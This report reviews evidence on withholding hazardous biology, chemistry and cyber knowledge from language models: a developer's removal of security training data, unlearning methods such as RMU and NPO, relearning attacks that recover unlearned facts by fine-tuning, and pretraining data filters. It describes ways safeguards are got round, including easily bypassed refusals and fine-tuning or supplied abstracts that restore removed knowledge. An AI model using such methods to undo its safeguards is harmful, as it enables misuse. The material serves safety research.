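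Secrecy probably explains part of the lack of public studies. A group that found an especially effective way to bring out a model's ability with poisons would have good reason not to publish it. The lack is therefore weak evidence about how much current models could help.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In computer security, the most informative case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a commercial model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in October 2026. It was the best open-weight model in early December. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, including reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of fields.

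*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of what Moonshot did about hacking. Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as post-training increased. It traced the rise to security-related content mixed into the general data for *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the public release, Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

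The company then compared the released model with a similar version trained without the removal. In each task, the model received a program's source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to produce a working attack in a controlled environment. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores on the same test for Kimi K3 and an open model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company.

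| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but this effect is small beside the improvement over Kimi K3. The score rose by 47.7 points over Kimi K3's and would have risen by 57.2 without the removal, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the gain.

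Allowing three attempts may make the effect look smaller than it is, because differences can shrink when scores are near the top of a test. If every task were equally hard and each attempt were independent, a model that solved 90.5% of tasks in three tries would succeed on about 54% of single tries, and one that solved 81% would succeed on about 43%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so these figures are rough.

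The remaining five-sixths of the gain may have come from general improvements in coding and in long tasks, which could produce hacking ability on their own. In that case, a better filter would achieve little more. The filter may also have missed a lot of security material, since ordinary programming data are full of bug reports and fixes. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro on top of K3, so the model presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. To separate these explanations, someone would have to remove security material from pretraining too, and nobody has published such a test at this scale.

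AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a less demanding goal than making the model harmless. Maier adds that, by Moonshot's account, K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A small cut may be enough to meet that standard. On Moonshot's figures, the model would have beaten DeepSeek's without the removal and falls below it with the removal. But because the standard is relative, cyber capability can rise with every release as long as another developer's model is ahead.

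### Has anyone checked the released weights?

Moonshot has not published its exploit test, so outsiders can't rerun it or judge how closely its tasks resemble the data the company removed. They can examine the model itself, since its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, offers all 2.8 trillion parameters.

Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model refused almost all direct requests for harmful help but that its refusals were easy to get around. They tested the model's willingness to help, so their results don't show how much ability the data removal took away. No one appears to have published how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the missing 9.5 points. Without that measurement, nobody can tell whether the released model lacks the ability or still has it and only needs it drawn out.

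Government testers did examine the previous model, Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives K3's overall score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. These figures can't be compared with Moonshot's, which come from different tasks, but they are outside evidence that K3 was well short of the frontier in July. About three months later, on Moonshot's own test, K3's filtered successor solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 had.

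### Trained to hack, or good at code?

Maier concludes from Moonshot's account that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose and that the ability came with broad coding data. That doesn't quite fit the account, which also lists security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Someone chose those tasks, though perhaps with defence in mind. The account better supports the view that some of the ability came from deliberate practice on security problems and some from the rest of the training.

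The size of the removal's effect and outside testing of K3 both suggest that general skill was the larger part. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the AI security company Irregular, attributes K3's lead over GLM-5.2 largely to reliability over long sessions. K3 kept track of where it was in a task, interpreted its tools' output correctly and recovered from approaches that failed. The same abilities would also help with harmless work, such as reconciling a year of invoices. In some runs, K3 did relevant research on software flaws but couldn't carry it through to a confirmed result, as one would expect of a model that had the knowledge but needed more skill.

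That kind of skill has been improving quickly. The company Irregular reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, one of the tests it uses. If the missing skill is persistence and care over a long task, a developer can't remove it and still sell a good programming assistant.

Specific facts still matter, as a case from Epoch AI shows. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) examines the time between when a repair to a web browser's code is published and when the update reaches people's computers. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. A published repair points to the flaw it fixes, so the fact an attacker needs is short and public. Filtering GLM-5.3's training data could not have withheld that fact, because it did not exist when the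 model was trained. The model used its coding skill to build the attack from the published repair. The browser's developers could do more than filtering can by shipping updates sooner.

Defenders need most of the same skills as attackers. Moonshot argues, according to AsiaOne, that open models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Finding a flaw takes the same work whether someone means to repair it or exploit it, and the tasks differ only after that. Moonshot tested the later step, producing a working attack, which is probably the easiest part to remove. But defenders also write test attacks to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix.

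### The price of a wrong guess

Withholding a fact creates a stronger barrier in some fields than in others, because some guesses take longer to check than others. Suppose a task depends on one setting with 1,024 possible values, so the missing fact amounts to 10 bits of information. Someone who can test a value every second can try them all in about 17 minutes. If each test takes a week, as a kiln firing might, trying them all will take nearly 20 years.

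Feedback in computer security is usually fast. A program can try something, see whether it worked and try again with no human help. Tasks with quick automatic checks also suit reinforcement learning, so models can practise on huge numbers of them. In biology and chemistry, a computer can check a prediction only against another prediction. Testing it experimentally requires a laboratory, where a single attempt can take days or weeks.

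| | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is specific to harm | Data on certain groups of viruses, and some short steps in procedures | Often only the goal, plus details of particular substances | Details of individual flaws, many of them public once someone repairs them |
| What harmless work shares | Molecular biology, laboratory technique and medical research on the same viruses | Knowledge of toxicity and of how to make molecules | Coding, persistence in long tasks and the search for flaws |
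| Cost of checking a guess | High: days or weeks in a laboratory | High: someone has to make and test the substance, at some personal risk | Low: often seconds or minutes on a computer |
| Quality of public evidence | Good for protein models, which have matched comparisons, but the tests measure prediction only | Poor: one famous demonstration and no matched comparison | Fair: one matched comparison on an unpublished test, and outside tests of overall skill |

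On this evidence, removing dangerous knowledge seems most likely to work in biology, where some of that knowledge is specific and mistakes are slow to correct. It seems least likely to work in computer security, because most of the ability comes from skills that every programmer wants, and a model can find missing details by trial and error. Chemistry is harder to judge because checking results is as slow as in biology, but the one good example depended on a goal that no filter could have removed.

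The biology column combines two kinds of model that may behave differently. A protein model learns about a virus only from sequences that carry a database label. A chatbot's model learns about the same virus from textbooks, news stories, vaccine papers and forum arguments, and it also learns to reason about that material. Such text is much harder to sort cleanly than labeled sequences, and a developer who has already trained the model may prefer to try removing the knowledge from it.

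## Does unlearning remove knowledge from a trained model?

A developer who finds hazardous knowledge in a trained model can try unlearning, which may remove the knowledge or only hide it. Someone chatting with the model can't tell which happened, because the answer is useless either way. The difference matters once the weights are public, because fine-tuning may bring back the hidden knowledge.

Researchers first worked on unlearning largely to protect privacy. European law lets people ask a company to erase their data, but deleting a record from a database doesn't remove what a model has learned from it. The same methods later looked like a way to remove hazardous knowledge without paying to pretrain the model again.

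### A set to forget and a set to retain

The developer starts with two collections of text. The *forget set* contains examples of the knowledge to remove, and the *retain set* contains examples of what the model should keep. Further training then makes the model worse on the forget set while holding it steady on the retain set. Many methods do this by minimising a total of two losses:

L = L_forget + λ × L_retain

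The number λ sets how strongly the training protects the retained knowledge.

The simplest family of methods, *gradient ascent*, runs training in reverse to raise the model's loss on the forget set. Suppose a model gives a probability of 1/2 to the word "iron" when asked what colours celadon, which is a loss of 1 bit. Gradient ascent lowers the probability to 1/4, and eventually to 1/1,024, where the loss is 10 bits. A probability can always get smaller, so the process has no natural stopping point, and the longer it continues, the more it damages the rest of the model. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) solves this by no longer lowering a word's probability once the model is uncertain enough about it. A popular older variant, *negative preference optimisation* (NPO), only slows the process. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, cites a proof that NPO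 diverges exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

The other main family scrambles the model's *internal representations*, the long lists of numbers into which each layer converts the text for the next layer to use. *Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) pushes these lists towards a random target when the model reads text from the forget set, and keeps them close to their old values for everything else:

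L = ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here h is the current representation, h₀ is the representation before unlearning, u is a random direction, c sets how far to push h in that direction, and α plays the same role as λ. When the input concerns the forbidden subject, the later layers receive something close to noise.

Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by their purpose. Gradient ascent is meant to remove knowledge, while RMU and training a model to reply "I don't know" are meant to suppress it. They add that, according to a growing body of research, methods meant to remove knowledge may only suppress it.

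### WMDP and the first results

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public test of hazardous knowledge. The test, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. An early version had 4,157 questions, and the released set has 3,668, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026).

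The questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Experts wrote them about knowledge that leads up to it, borders on it or forms part of it, and left out any questions they judged sensitive. They kept 122 of the rejected biology questions private and later tested two models on them. Both models did about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning, which is some evidence that the proxy works. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score doesn't show that it is dangerous, because it may be unable to put the facts together.

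The same paper introduced RMU, first called CUT. The early version pushed the model's representations towards those of a novice, rather than towards a random target as RMU later did. On Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, it lowered the biology score from 65.5% to 29.3% and the computer security score from 42.9% to 24.9%, where guessing would score 25%. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, so the method was less precise than these averages suggest. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to general ability.

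Unlearning can also damage knowledge of subjects with no obvious link to the forget set. A model stores different facts in overlapping representations, and Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* that removing some facts could degrade others.

The WMDP team looked for hidden knowledge by training simple classifiers to read the answers off the unlearned models' internal representations, but these did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for a prompt that would extract an answer succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50 steps but had still failed on the unlearned one after 2,500. The team concluded that the method had done more than mask the knowledge. However, these checks left the weights unchanged, and someone who has downloaded a model can change them.

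### Retraining on some facts and testing the rest

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that does change the weights. One version uses the years of well-known events in the twentieth century. Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, for example, and the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980. The test has four steps:

1. Choose facts that the model knows and that give no clue to one another, and divide them at random into five groups.
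2. Unlearn all five groups, until the model does badly on them.
3. Fine-tune the model on four of the groups, a total of 628 questions with their answers.
4. Test it on the fifth group, 157 questions that were not in the fine-tuning.

Suppose Pac-Man is in the fifth group. The fine-tuning data cover Juan Carlos and hundreds of other events, but nothing in them indicates that the answer for Pac-Man is 1980. Choosing correctly among four equally likely years takes 2 bits of information, which the data don't contain. The model could get one answer right by luck, but if it does well on the whole group, the information must already have been in its weights, and the fine-tuning elicited it without teaching it.

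Deeb and Roger also define removal exactly. If Y is the answer to a question, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, the information is gone only when

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

This means someone who studied the new weights would be no better at guessing the answer than someone who had never seen them. No one can calculate this quantity for a large model, but a high score on the fifth group shows it is above zero.

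They applied the test mainly to Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, after unlearning by gradient ascent with a retain set, RMU, or training on wrong answers. The three sets of facts were the years, facts from MMLU, and facts from a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They measured the *recovery rate*, which is the unlearned model's score on the fifth group after fine-tuning divided by the original model's score after the same fine-tuning. It was at least 88% for every method on all three sets.

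Because random guessing scores 25%, the 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge came back. If the original model scored 64%, for example, an 88% recovery rate would mean a score of 56%, or about four-fifths of the original's advantage over guessing. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, fine-tuning brought back much of the model's knowledge of the years.

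### The invented birthdays

Real events might contain clues to one another that nobody has noticed. To rule this out, Deeb and Roger invented people with random names and birth years, taught these to the model by fine-tuning, and then ran the test. At first the model recovered the birth years too. Then a reviewer asked about duplicate names, and they found that some names appeared more than once with different birth years. After they removed the duplicates, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, but still high for RMU.

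A rate below 35% means the removal was nearly complete, since guessing would give at least 25%. As a check, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never learned the birthdays and fine-tuned it on four of the groups. It scored at most 31.2% on the fifth.

So unlearning can apparently remove some information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining, which makes them easier to erase. But they tried only one set of invented facts, which may instead have been easier to erase because they were random. Either way, the result weakens a lot of other evidence. For example, the popular benchmark TOFU tests whether models can forget facts that they learned by fine-tuning, all of them about fictitious authors, and success there may not carry over to hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

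A low score on this test doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed, because a method could hide each fact separately, so that uncovering some would leave the others hidden. Deeb and Roger built a model that hid certain birthdays while still giving others from the same list. Its score on the hidden ones had fallen from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning raised it to 83%, so the test can detect at least one selective kind of hiding. The test can't be used on skills such as programming, where learning one part helps with the rest. Even for facts, requiring strict independence greatly reduces the number of usable questions. Removing overlaps left only 785 of the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and computer security.

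### Could the model be refilling a gap?

One objection is that fast relearning may not mean the unlearning failed, because the model could be drawing on related knowledge. Suppose someone could cut everything about Harry Potter out of a model. The model would still know about boarding schools, wizards and British children's books, and that might let it rebuild a good deal from a few pages about Harry.

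The objection hardly affects the test with years, because facts about the Spanish monarchy wouldn't help a model work out when Pac-Man was released. It is a stronger objection to tests that measure how quickly a model regains a whole subject or skill.

Roger has replied that a gap which a little fine-tuning can fill offers poor protection anyway, since a person misusing the model could fill it too. People might also be able to infer the missing knowledge from the gap itself. For example, if a model had learned the opposite of every fact, anyone who noticed the pattern could work out the truth. Roger's reply seems right for open-weight models, because what matters there is how easily someone can recover the knowledge, whatever the reason.

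An experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) suggests that related knowledge isn't the whole explanation. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English only. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical on both Korean and English text. Judged by its behaviour, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean almost perfectly.

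When Lee and colleagues then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. Both had learned English from the same text and behaved the same way, so the advantage must have come from a trace of Korean in the weights that didn't appear in the outputs. A third model, which started from random weights and learned only by imitating the English-only model, was about as slow to learn Korean as the model it imitated. The same pattern appeared when the forgotten skill was multiplication and division. These models had only about 100 million parameters, and a whole language is far more knowledge than a few hazardous facts.

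### Why unlearned knowledge returns

Unlearned knowledge can return even after fine-tuning on data that contain none of it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that an earlier study by Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning is about as robust as the fine-tuning that teaches models to refuse, because both mostly obscure knowledge without removing it. Two studies from 2026 offer explanations.

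In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the effect to sentence form. Using TOFU, they made a model forget ten fictitious authors, then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless sets of questions. One set asked about the same authors, for example where one was born, but never asked for their names. The other asked for the names of different authors, in the same form as the forgotten questions. The model recovered the forgotten names more often after the second set. In one case, after 50 steps of gradient ascent, the names returned quickly with the second set and not at all with the first.

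This contradicts an earlier benchmark, BLUR, which found that fine-tuning on text about a related topic revived the most knowledge. Yoon and colleagues noticed that BLUR's sets of text differed in size, so some models received more fine-tuning than others. When they gave every model the same number of steps and took its highest score, related text lost most of its advantage. In a test on Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text worked about as well as related text.

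Their explanation is that unlearning on a forget set full of similar sentences partly teaches the model to fail on that kind of sentence, and that training on similar sentences reverses this. They propose paraphrasing the forget set in many different ways before unlearning, which reduced relearning and did less damage to other abilities. But their main evidence comes from TOFU's fine-tuned facts, which may be unusually easy to remove.

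In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how unlearning changes a model's internal representations of text. A representation contains thousands of numbers, but most of the variation between texts lies along a few directions, which they call *dominant components*. They call the many remaining directions *minor components*. They found that unlearning mainly moves representations along the dominant components, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of that movement. Changes along minor components are much harder to reverse.

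In their simplified mathematical model, the share of a change that relearning reverses is roughly

1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

where σ² is the amount of variation along the direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose c × σ² × T is 3 for a dominant component. Relearning then reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variation, the same number of steps reverses only 3%. Ordinary unlearning therefore makes most of its changes where fine-tuning can undo them most cheaply.

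The two explanations are compatible. Sentences of the same form probably share the dominant components, so training on some would affect the others. That could also be why retraining works so well in Deeb and Roger's test, where all the questions have the same multiple-choice form, but nobody appears to have checked this.

### How well do the best defences hold?

Xiao and colleagues used this finding to build a defence that ignores the dominant components when calculating the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes into the minor ones. It worked best on top of a method that removes the dominant components from each weight update (Sondej and Yang, 2025, *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*). Xiao and colleagues then ran Deeb and Roger's test on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

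| Facts | Original model | RMU: after unlearning | RMU: after retraining | Combined defence: after unlearning | Combined defence: after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| WMDP computer security | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| Years of events | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

With the combined defence, retraining recovered almost none of the model's original accuracy above chance in biology, about a seventh on the questions about years, and about a fifth in computer security. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only slightly, from 65.1% to between 63.8% and 64.7%. These are the best published results on this test of retraining among the methods described here, and the recovery rates are far below the 88% found in 2024.

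These results still don't show that a developer could safely publish such a model. The retraining data deliberately excludes the facts being tested, while a real attacker may have a textbook and could teach the model its contents. Xiao and colleagues also focused on relearning and did not test specially written prompts. In biology, the result depended on how many dominant components they removed. When they removed two instead of eight, the score after retraining was 36.7%.

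Other recent defences also slow relearning without stopping it:

- *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested Zephyr-7B on WMDP biology. With NPO alone, relearning from 60 examples raised the score from 26% to 63%. With the paper's added defence, it was 36% after the same number of examples.
- *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports less recovery on a model with 3 billion parameters, after both harmful and ordinary fine-tuning. The tests that retrained every weight used TOFU.
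- Lee and colleagues mix the weights of an unlearned model with random noise, then repair the damage by training the result to imitate the unlearned model. On small models trained for the experiment, the strongest version resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing. On WMDP, they tested a 2-billion-parameter model in seven attack scenarios. Relearning was slower in all the WMDP tests, but MMLU scores fell by an average of 4.88%.

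A defence may also seem to succeed only because it has ruined the model. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) tested several methods on the computer security part of WMDP. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 44.6% to 27.0%, but further training raised it to 42.4%. With three methods based on gradient ascent or NPO, the score stayed near 25%, but the model's MMLU score was also near 25%, so it was guessing on both tests. One of those three methods worked better on a model with 14 billion parameters. That model scored 27.5% on the security questions after further training, and its MMLU score fell much less, from about 79% to 69%.

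Most of these results come from the people who designed the defences, and earlier defences have failed against testers who tried harder. Deeb and Roger tried a wide range of fine-tuning settings on RepNoise, an earlier method intended to resist fine-tuning, and recovered as much as they could get from the original model with fine-tuning. A defence that survives one form of fine-tuning may fail against another, so the new figures are upper limits on how well these methods protect a model.

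### Removing a behaviour instead

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from producing harmful answers by *pruning*, or setting chosen weights to zero. They started with harmful answers from versions of each model whose safeguards no longer worked. For each weight, they estimated how much harder those answers would be to produce without it. They then pruned the weights that mattered most for harmful answers, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

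Pruning about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers had also disabled the model's ability to refuse. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights. The change can be described compactly, since a list of those weights would take up only about 95 to 180 kilobytes.

The same weights contributed to different kinds of harm. For instance, when Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights they had identified from malware, the models also produced less hate speech and fewer instructions for physical violence. They kept most of their other abilities, but followed instructions less well and refused some innocent questions about money. The small set of weights can't produce harm without the rest of the network. It was much easier to isolate in models that had been through refusal training, which suggests that this training reorganises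 the network as well as changing its replies.

The knowledge largely remained. Pruned models could still recognise a harmful request and explain why it was dangerous. Fine-tuning on harmful examples mostly restored their ability to answer, though some of these answers looked like harmful advice but contained nothing usable.

Ren and colleagues suggest that suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge, whereas privacy law may require true removal. Suppression is reasonable for a closed model, because the developer controls the weights and a model that understands harm is useful for moderating content. It is a poor safeguard for a model whose weights are released, because fine-tuning can undo it.

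Orgad and colleagues tried the same pruning method on factual knowledge but could not separate that knowledge from the model's other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis that facts are easier to withhold than willingness was about filtering training data, so this result does not necessarily contradict it. By the end of pretraining, a model may have stored a fact in weights that it also uses for thousands of other facts.

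## Does leaving hazardous text out of the training data work?

Data filtering avoids the hardest part of unlearning, which is finding a piece of knowledge in a trained network and removing it. Instead, before training begins, the developer has to find every document that teaches the hazardous subject among hundreds of millions that don't. Nobody can read that many documents, so a program has to sort them, and it will make mistakes.

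### How a filter sorts documents

A filter scores each document by how likely it is to contain hazardous material, then removes those above a chosen threshold. *Recall* is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes, and *precision* is the share of removed documents that were hazardous. Lowering the threshold improves recall but usually reduces precision. Hazardous documents that the filter misses can teach the model what the developer wanted to withhold, while removing harmless documents also removes useful knowledge.

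O'Brien and colleagues used two filters in sequence. The first, which took little compute, was a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. A language model extracted the terms from 15,231 papers on hazard-related biology, part of a collection that accompanies the WMDP test. A term stayed on the list only if at least 40% of its appearances in the team's set of biology papers were in those 15,231. About 92% of the 410 million web documents used for pretraining contained fewer than two of the terms, so they went into the training data without further checks.

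The other tool was a classifier, a small language model that the team trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge also appears on the web in lectures, news stories and exam questions. So the team had a language model rewrite papers in those forms, and also added ordinary web pages to the training data. They split long documents into pieces and removed the whole document if the classifier scored any piece above the threshold.

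O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105, so they removed a document even if the classifier gave it barely more than a 1% chance of being hazardous. The two tools together removed 4.96% of the documents in the mid-training data at that threshold, compared with 2.02% at a threshold of 0.5. The most thorough version of the pipeline added only 0.83% to the computing needed to train a model.

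On its own, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazard-related documents in a test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazard-related. The 44% overstates how precise the blocklist would be on web text, because about a third of the test set was hazard-related, a far higher share than on the web. In the pretraining data, the blocklist flagged 8.42% of documents. Adding the classifier with a threshold of 0.5 cut that to 0.94%, so the classifier rated only about one in nine of the flagged documents as more likely hazardous than not.

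### What gets past a 99% filter

Suppose a developer wants a model that knows nothing about celadon glaze. In this invented example, 400,000 of the 400 million training documents explain the glaze. A filter catches 99% of those and wrongly removes 1% of the rest.

| Documents | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Explain celadon | 396,000 | 4,000 |
| Don't explain celadon | 3,996,000 | 395,604,000 |

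The filter removes about ten harmless documents for every one about celadon, so its precision is 9%. It still misses 4,000 explanations of celadon.

Whether 4,000 documents are enough to teach the model a fact depends on how many of them mention it. Nearly all will mention the iron and the lack of oxygen. The models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained stored facts well after about 1,000 appearances, so the filter has probably failed to withhold the basic rule. But suppose only 50 of the original documents describe one potter's unusual way of cooling the kiln. The filter has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, chance of catching all 50, and on average only 0.5 documents survive. Filtering therefore works better for rare, specialised details than for facts that many people repeat.

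That calculation assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent, which they rarely are. If all 50 descriptions are on one potters' forum and use slang that wasn't in the classifier's training data, the classifier may miss every one.

The number of explanations that get past the filter also grows with the training data. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection pretrained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, nearly 48 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used for pretraining. With the same error rates and share of celadon pages, about 190,000 explanations would get through.

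### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues published the final version of their study at a machine-learning conference in 2026. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount of text. The "strong" filter used only the blocklist, so it removed every flagged document. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining but used both the blocklist and the classifier in mid-training. The researchers replaced the documents removed in mid-training with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, so that the model still trained on plenty of science.

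The main test was the biology part of WMDP, but many of its multiple-choice questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore gave three other models the answer choices without the questions and dropped the 405 questions that all three still got right, leaving 868. They also ran a completion test, which scores each answer separately and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability.

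| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining documents removed | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Mid-training documents removed | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Hazard proxy, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazard proxy, completion | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the completion test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of what remained may be skill at spotting likely answers, and some may be ordinary biology that the filter wasn't meant to remove. Training a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 other multiple-choice questions raised both scores on the hazard proxy by about two points and left the gap between them unchanged, so the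 filtered models weren't simply less used to the format.

The general scores show no clear damage, though they vary too much to rule out a small loss. On one of the four tests, which asks for the last word of a passage, the model with the weak filter scored 54.1% and the unfiltered one 47.1%. Removing biology papers shouldn't improve this skill by seven points, so the difference probably comes from chance or from the replacement documents. Either could also hide a loss of a few points on other tests.

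O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information. They had a language model rewrite the hazard-related papers with errors and added the altered papers to the mid-training data. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering, and the altered papers often raised the models' scores on the hazard proxy. The team suspects that the biological vocabulary made the models better at guessing, and that the scattered errors didn't produce a coherent false belief.

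### Putting the text back

For open-weight models, the important test is whether someone can teach the model the missing material afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WMDP's collection of 24,453 hazard-related papers for two passes, totaling about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The longest run they found in earlier tests of this kind was 3,000 steps. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models' scores, though it quickly undid the suppression method they used for comparison.

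This is far better than unlearning usually manages, presumably because a filtered model has to learn the subject rather than be reminded of it.

But the test doesn't show that recovery is expensive. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be the bottleneck, and point out that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. That sum included writing the test questions, so collecting the papers alone would have cost less. But truly dangerous material should be harder to collect than these proxy papers.

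The team may also have stopped fine-tuning too soon to see the models recover. They used about 0.06% as many tokens as in the original training. The filtered protein models that Maiwald and colleagues tested caught up with their unfiltered counterparts, but some needed up to 0.44%. The two kinds of model are too different for a close comparison, but models that resisted 300 million tokens of fine-tuning might still recover with ten times as many.

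A person can also give the model the missing text in a prompt. To test this, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazard-related papers. An expert should have been able to answer each question from memory, while anyone else would have needed the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a model's internal representations of chosen material, largely stopped them from using the abstract.

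The team then combined the two approaches by fine-tuning the models and giving them the abstracts. No model withstood this, even those with both filtering and circuit breaking. Fine-tuning seems to have removed the protection that circuit breaking added, and filtering had never stopped models from using information they were given.

These questions tested reading, because each question's abstract contained the answer. A real project would require someone to find the right documents, combine several of them and notice what they leave out. The result shows that a filtered model can use a fact it never learned, but it doesn't show how well the model could use a whole literature.

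### Anthropic's smaller effect

Anthropic ran its own experiment at about the same time, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The filter covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic compared several classifiers by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 only when both are perfect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written rules, scored highest at 0.96 but was too expensive to run on the whole training set. A much smaller model that Anthropic had fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94.

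Chen and colleagues then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. With the small classifier as the filter, the score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Tests of prose, code, general knowledge, and harmless chemistry and biology showed no significant loss, and the results for maths were noisy. The unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to begin with, so a drop of about three points meant losing a third of it. Each score has an error margin of 0.4 points, so the exact share is uncertain.

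The team also had Sonnet check the documents that the small classifier flagged. This should have reduced mistakes, but the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues suspect the problem was the labelled documents they used to test the classifiers. They had no real ones, so they used documents written by a language model, which may not resemble those on the web. A developer who chose a filter by its score on such a test could have picked the one that didn't work.

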